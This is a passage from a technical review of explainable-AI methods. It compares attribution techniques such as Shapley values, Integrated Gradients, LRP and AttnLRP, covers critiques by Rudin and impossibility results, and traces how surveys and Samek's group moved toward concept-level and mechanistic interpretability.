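The occlusion scores add up to 4, twice the output, because each kind of glove gets full credit for both pairs. Shapley values split the credit between the two kinds because neither is useful alone, while Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the kind in short supply. Even the inventors of Integrated Gradients call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer its answer to the Shapley values. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) reports that the two methods can also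 differ widely on a function that returns the larger of two numbers, which arises naturally in rectifier networks.

### Beyond single heatmaps

The review extends these methods in four directions, one of which is to score combinations of features. In a mortality study of 14,407 people, interaction scores showed that the effect of age depended on sex, a pattern hidden by single-feature scores. The risk was slightly higher for women at young ages and much higher for men at around 60.

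Samek and colleagues also extend LRP to models that are not neural networks. They rewrite a clustering method such as k-means as an equivalent network, without retraining, and run LRP on that. Another extension explains how probable a class is relative to the other classes. In a photograph of a car and a locomotive, both objects raise the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive counts against that class in this kind of explanation.

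The remaining extension, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), covers whole datasets. Researchers had found cases such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures largely by chance while looking through heatmaps, and nobody can look through millions. SpRAy automates most of the search. It computes a heatmap for every picture, then blurs and standardizes the heatmaps so that small shifts do not matter. A clustering algorithm groups similar heatmaps, and each group represents a typical way of reaching the decision. A person then needs to examine only the groups and the outliers.

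SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's decisions on horses into those based on the horse, the hurdles and the copyright tag. On VGG-16, a small set of outliers in the class "garbage truck" revealed a watermark in the bottom-left corner of some pictures. The watermark occurs only in the training data, so relying on it lowers the network's performance on new pictures. The copyright tag on the horse pictures instead inflated the test results.

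SpRAy works with any explanation method, but speed matters at this scale. At the rates measured on VGG-16, a million heatmaps take about 80 minutes with LRP, two days with Integrated Gradients and nearly five days with occlusion.

### The age classifier

Samek and colleagues use a worked example to show how explanations can guide repairs to a model. They took VGG-16, a network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, and trained it to sort faces into eight age groups using the 26,580 pictures of the Adience dataset. It chose the right group for 56.5% of the test pictures and came within one group for 90.0%.

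The first heatmaps, made with occlusion, gradients and a single LRP rule, were hard to read, but a mixture of LRP rules gave clearer ones. Baldness reasonably counted as evidence for both the group aged 0 to 2 and the group over 60, but a broad smile counted as evidence against being over 60. Samek and colleagues attribute this false cue to the dataset's uneven mix of ages.

They then added a training stage on about 260,000 pictures of celebrities, chosen to balance the ages, before training on Adience again. They expected more of the older people in these pictures to be smiling. Accuracy rose to 63.0%, or 96.0% if guesses one age group off count as correct, and smiles no longer counted against old age in the example pictures. But the network had picked up a new false cue, glasses on older men.

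The example does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the smile cue, because the network had also been trained on many more faces. A user who follows the advice to try different settings until the heatmaps make sense risks settling on the heatmap that best fits their expectations.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Repairs of this kind make sense only if the black box is worth keeping. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use self-explainable models from the start for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. She calls it a myth that these models are necessarily less accurate. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether people will be arrested again. According to Rudin, three simple rules based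 on age and past crimes are equally accurate.

Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box must be partly wrong, because a perfect explanation could replace the model. This applies most directly to surrogates such as LIME, since Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. LRP and Integrated Gradients work on the network itself. Both produce heatmaps, which Rudin criticizes for showing which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog gets essentially the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, repeats Rudin's proposal to bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no self-explainable model is similarly accurate.

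Samek and colleagues cite Rudin's arguments and accept that self-explainable models are useful for many tasks. But they argue that such models are less helpful for explaining an existing black box, because a self-explainable copy would have to match it on every possible input. They add that self-explainable models may be less accurate or slower.

The point about existing models is sound, since an auditor often has no say in which model a company uses. The point about accuracy is weaker because the review tests no self-explainable model. For records with meaningful features, the pneumonia results of Caruana and colleagues support Rudin. Images are a harder case. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages there, but maintains that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

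### Explanations without an answer key

Nobody can check a heatmap of a real network against a correct one because, as Samek and colleagues point out, an expert would already have to understand the network to supply one. They consider the other ways to evaluate explanations incomplete. Pixel-flipping is indirect, and axioms are too general to determine whether an explanation is good. Artificial data with known answers allow a direct test but may not resemble real problems. They leave open what an optimal explanation would be.

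*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) extends this objection. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure varies with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. In the paper's simplest version, a measurement is x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is unrelated to it. The best model is x₁ + x₂. If y is 1 and x₂ is 5, then x₁ is −4 and the scores are −4 and 5, so the only positive score goes to the feature unrelated to the target.

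The methods in the review agree on linear models like this one, so their agreement does not mean they are right about the target. Pixel-flipping would not reveal the problem either, because removing x₂ does spoil the prediction. Haufe and colleagues show that self-explainable models have the same weakness, which also limits Rudin's alternative. The scores correctly describe the model's arithmetic, so the objection applies most to using heatmaps for scientific discovery, which the review promotes with examples from medicine, neuroscience and chemistry.

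*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a reference input. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, which neural networks easily form, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

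For example, the one-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method with a reference of zero gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g, so a user cannot tell from the score which way the output will move.

The theorems cover SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, although Bilodeau and colleagues include these three methods in their experiments. They did not test LRP or plain occlusion. Plain occlusion is not complete, as the glove example shows. They recommend defining the exact question first, then answering it directly by running the model many times on altered inputs.

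Later work finds limits in simpler settings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Explaining a model and certifying it

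Samek and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from certifying it, and they do not claim that explanations make a model safe. Explanations can expose faulty strategies on the inputs someone has examined, but certification would have to cover every possible input. After the repair of the age classifier, heatmaps revealed the glasses as a false cue, but they could not rule out others on faces that nobody had checked.

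The review gives two further reasons for caution. A heatmap is a summary, so a sound strategy and a faulty one can produce the same picture. An adversary can also manipulate heatmaps, either by altering a model so that its explanations change drastically while its predictions stay the same, or by changing an input imperceptibly to produce almost any explanation. For safety-critical uses, Samek and colleagues therefore call for further steps, possibly including formal verification, which proves mathematically how a system behaves.

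## How widely the surveys are cited, and how later surveys redraw the field

OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, counted 1,213 citations of the 2021 review in April 2026. In autumn 2026, Korea University's repository showed 1,800 citations of the 2018 tutorial in Web of Science and 2,281 in Scopus.

These figures cannot be used to rank the two surveys, because the tutorial has had three more years to collect citations and each database counts only the publications it indexes. Web of Science selects its journals strictly, Scopus covers more journals, and OpenAlex also includes many preprints. For the tutorial, the Scopus figure is 27% higher than the Web of Science figure.

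A database also has to match different references to the same work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) dates the tutorial to 2018, while *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo, 2021) dates it to 2017. Citations of the ITU article are even harder to count because it circulated as a preprint before the journal version appeared. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite the preprint, so a count of citations to the journal version alone would miss theirs.

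The tutorial also won the journal *Digital Signal Processing*'s 2022 Best Paper Prize, which honours work from the previous five years, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *BIFOLD AI researchers receive DSP Best Paper Prize* (2022). All three authors belong to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute.

### How other surveys sort the same methods

Authors can cite a survey without using its classification. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who cover about 400 publications, cite the tutorial for a definition of understandability, by which a model is understandable if people can grasp what it does without having its internal structure explained. This is close to the tutorial's "functional" understanding. Their table of research goals lists the ITU preprint under transferability, informativeness and confidence, but not under trustworthiness, although the need to verify systems was the first argument in the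 ITU article.

They define the tutorial's main terms differently. For them, interpretability is a property a model has by design, and explainability covers anything done to make a model's workings clear to a given audience. In the tutorial, by contrast, a prototype of a boat is an interpretation of a network, even though nobody could read that network directly.

They mainly divide the field into transparent models and post-hoc explanations. Transparent models have three levels. At the lowest, people can analyse mathematically how the model produces its outputs. At the next, they can also understand each of its parts, and at the highest they can work through the whole calculation themselves. Post-hoc explanations come in six kinds: texts, visualizations, local explanations, examples, simplified models and feature relevance. These kinds overlap. A heatmap of the horse picture with the copyright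 tag fits three of them, because it is a visualization, scores features and concerns a single prediction.

This scheme blurs the distinction the ITU article used to argue for LRP. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe relevance scores as a measure of how sensitive the output is to each feature, which fits sensitivity analysis but not LRP. They discuss deep Taylor decomposition under multi-layer networks and LRP under convolutional networks, the usual type for images, although Samek and his co-authors present deep Taylor decomposition as the theory behind LRP. Their division of methods for convolutional networks does resemble the tutorial's, separating methods that trace an output back to the input from methods that show what the inner layers respond to in general.

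Vilone and Longo's 2021 survey sorts methods first by what the user receives, which can be numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture, and then by the type of model they explain. It grew out of a broader survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: a Systematic Review* (2020), for which they searched Google Scholar for three phrases, read the first ten pages of results and followed the bibliographies until they found no new articles.

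Sorting by output helps someone who needs, say, a written explanation. But it puts heatmaps from LRP and from sensitivity analysis on the same branch, although the rooster example showed that they answer different questions. Printing the same relevance scores as a list would move them to another branch. Both groups of authors used the tutorial as a source and built their own categories.

### Samek's overviews from 2019 to 2025

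Samek's own classification also changed. In 2019, between the tutorial and the review, he and Müller wrote *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book. The chapter adds the question of who an explanation is for. A patient may need to know only that their blood sugar is too high, while a doctor may want to see an unusual relation between blood values. A hospital or regulator may be more interested in the patterns the system has learned from many patients.

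The chapter distinguishes four kinds of content. Two, what a network has learned and why it made a single prediction, correspond to what the tutorial calls interpretation and explanation. The others are the model's overall strategies, which SpRAy reveals, and training examples that represent what the model has learned. Samek and Müller also separate the question a method answers from how someone uses the answer. A user might ask why a network classified a picture as a car, or why as a car and not a truck, and might use the answer to check the model, improve it or make it smaller.

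The chapter groups methods differently from the 2021 review. It puts gradients and occlusion together because both test how the model reacts to changes in the input, and it discusses SmoothGrad next to LIME because both sample the neighbourhood of an input. The review later put occlusion and gradients in separate families and moved SmoothGrad to the gradient methods.

Samek and Müller also connect explanation with the tutorial's prototypes. One perturbation method looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the score low, and activation maximization can be seen as looking for the smallest change to a grey picture that makes the score high.

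The chapter is more critical of evaluation methods than the ITU article. Samek and Müller point out that pixel-flipping cannot be the only test, because someone could design a method, such as occlusion, to do well on it directly. Another test, the "pointing game", checks whether the highest score lies on the object that the network is supposed to recognise. It would penalise a correct heatmap of a Clever Hans strategy, since the network is relying on something other than the object. A cleaner test trains a network to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence of otherwise irrelevant ones. If the network does this accurately, it must be using those two numbers, and the relevance scores should show it.

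The legal argument changed less. The chapter still says that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. It now places that right in Articles 13, 14 and 22, but adds that its practical implementation is unclear. Vilone and Longo's 2020 survey also attributes such a right to Article 22.

*Explainable AI Methods – A Brief Overview* (2022), by Andreas Holzinger, Samek and three co-authors, no longer groups methods into families and instead introduces 17 of them individually for beginners. It still covers LRP, LIME and SHAP, but also includes causal models, methods for graph neural networks and a system that combines a neural network with symbolic knowledge. Readers can easily look up a single method, but the overview leaves out the mathematical connections that the 2021 review had worked out.

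Samek wrote the 2023 chapter *Explainable Deep Learning* alone, and its subtitle lists "new developments" alongside methods and concepts. These developments seem to include concept-level explanations, which have a separate heading on his Fraunhofer HHI staff page, with six papers, all from 2023 or later. The 2021 review had put such methods under "other methods". His course titles moved in the same direction, from "Basics and Extensions" in 2020 to "From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI" in 2024.

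In 2024 Longo, the co-author of the two surveys by output format, led a large group, including Samek, that wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*. This manifesto classifies problems instead of methods, sorting more than two dozen into nine groups, including explanations for new types of AI, the evaluation of explanations and the harm that explanations can do. According to Samek's profile page at BIFOLD, a paper on the challenges and future directions of explainable AI won the 2025 Best Paper Award of the journal *Information Fusion*. The description fits the manifesto, which appeared in that journal.

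In June 2025, Samek and other members of a German expert platform published a white paper that is also organised around the audience. It covers who should be told what, how and for what purpose, which are largely the questions of the 2019 chapter.

### LRP for transformers

Most of the experiments in the three surveys used networks that classify pictures. Today's language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly let each token draw information from others. This step is called attention. For each token, the network computes a score sᵢ for every token it can draw on and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

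aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It then adds up the tokens' contents vᵢ, each multiplied by its weight aᵢ.

The LRP rules in the tutorial assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training. In attention, both factors of the product depend on the input. Suppose the attention weight a is 0.5 and the value v is 6, so their product is 3. Gradient times input gives 3 to each factor, which breaks conservation because the scores sum to 6 instead of 3. An earlier version of LRP for transformers, by Ameen Ali and colleagues (2022), treats the attention weight as a constant and gives the whole 3 to v. This restores the correct sum, but the scores leave out why the network attended to that token.

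*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), of which Samek is a co-author, divides the relevance equally, so each factor gets 1.5. The share of the attention weights then has to go back through the formula above. A Taylor expansion gives the rule

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

Transformers also rescale their activations at many points, which causes a different problem. Doubling the input to a rescaling step leaves its output almost unchanged, so the scores from gradient times input add up to about zero. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant and passes the relevance straight through.

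The rule for attention scores can give different explanations for two networks that behave identically, as in the tutorial's example of the maximum of two numbers. Suppose two tokens have the scores (1.1, 0), which give weights of about (0.75, 0.25), and all the relevance, 1, arrives at the first weight. The rule passes 1.1 · (1 − 0.75), or about 0.275, to the first score and nothing to the second. The constant term of the expansion absorbs the rest, so this step does not conserve relevance. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the rule now assigns about 0.525 and −0.25. This calculation does not show how much the weakness matters in trained models.

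Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5. They found it more faithful than competing methods, and it needed roughly as much computation as one pass back through the network. As in the earlier comparisons, the method's inventors ran the tests. A 2025 preprint by Leila Arras, Samek and colleagues, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, uses a task for which the correct explanation is partly known. The model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so a good explanation should point to the subject.

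LRP can therefore be adapted to transformers, but a heatmap explains less of a language model's behavior than of a classifier's, because a classifier makes one decision per picture and a language model makes one for every token it writes. Each new token depends on the prompt and the answer so far, so a complete set of heatmaps for a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer contains 219,900 scores. Someone who wants to know why the model reached a conclusion has to choose which of the 200 decisions to explain.

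The tutorial's prototypes fit language even less well. Activation maximization works in small steps, but words are discrete. The search could run through word embeddings instead, but the tutorial had already ruled those out as unreadable, and the search can end at a point that corresponds to no word.

Outside researchers also cannot run LRP on the strongest language models, because the companies that develop them do not release the weights.

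### From pixels to components

A heatmap can show that a network relied on a dog's head without showing whether the fur, the eyes or the shape of the ears mattered. In 2023, Achtibat, Samek and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation to narrow this down. The method runs LRP's backward pass through only one chosen component of a layer, such as a single neuron. The resulting heatmap shows which part of the picture that component responded to. Other pictures in which the component was highly relevant help a person recognise the concept.

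A person still has to look at the components one by one, which is impractical for large models. *Mechanistic Understanding and Validation of Large AI Models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Samek, automates this work:

1. For each component, collect the examples that activate it most strongly.
2. Feed these examples to a separate model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text as points in the same space, with matching pictures and captions close together.
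3. Average the points to obtain one position for the component.
4. Compare this position with those of other components or of a written phrase.

An engineer can then search a network for "watermark" as if it were a collection of documents. Relevance scores show which of the matching components contributed to a prediction. Dreyer and colleagues used this method to check a skin cancer classifier against the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs that includes asymmetry and irregular borders. They also traced components that responded to accidental cues back to the training pictures responsible.

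Dreyer and colleagues compare AI models with aeroplanes, whose engineers know what each part does. The tutorial had set aside this mechanistic understanding, and SemanticLens achieves only some of it. It labels a model's parts and estimates how much each matters, but it does not reconstruct how they work together. The labels also depend on the model that supplies them. In March 2025, BIFOLD reported that models trained without labelled examples, including CLIP, often learn representations that lead to correct predictions only through artefacts in the data. An auditor who uses CLIP to search for Clever Hans strategies may therefore be relying on a model that uses such strategies itself.

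A July 2025 BIFOLD news article, "Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains", presents LRP as one of the first methods for systematically explaining the decisions of neural networks. On its own, LRP explains a single decision, while SemanticLens describes the parts of a network that contribute to many decisions, and neither can replace the other.

### Feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability

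Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a separate line of research, try to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a network. They look for circuits, small groups of components that together carry out a task. Their surveys generally treat feature attribution, the scoring of inputs, as a neighbouring field. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list attribution as one of four approaches, beside behavioural, concept-based and mechanistic ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution, which is meant to explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic research, which is meant to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems.

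In practice the two fields share much of their mathematics. The standard way to find a circuit is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies the activation of one component from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. This requires a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a is the component's activation in the original run and a′ its activation in the other, the estimated effect is

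(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

This is the tutorial's Taylor formula, applied to a component inside the network instead of a pixel, with one of the two runs as the root point. It also relies on the unstable gradients that the tutorial and the review had criticised. *RelP* (Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Oliver Eberle and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the gradient with coefficients from LRP, which brought the estimates much closer to the results of real patching in several language models.

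This is better evidence for LRP than most pixel-flipping results, because activation patching measures a component's effect directly and takes its inputs from real prompts rather than noisy images. The evidence supports using LRP to quickly find candidate components, which researchers can then check by patching, but it does not show that a heatmap over a prompt gives a reader a correct idea of the model's reasoning.

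Samek's own group has moved in this direction too. The publication list at Fraunhofer HHI includes a 2025 preprint on using attribution to prune language models, find circuits and correct specific faults, and a May 2026 preprint titled *Judge Circuits*. In 2019, Samek and Müller had mentioned pruning as a possible use of explanations.

In June 2026 Samek, Longo, Holzinger and three others posted *The Case for Model Science*, subtitled "Verify, Explore, Steer, Refine". The ITU article's four reasons for explanation already included verification and improvement, but not steering, which means changing a model's behaviour on purpose. BIFOLD lists a September 2026 follow-up by many of the same authors, *Modelpedia*, a catalogue of findings about individual models.
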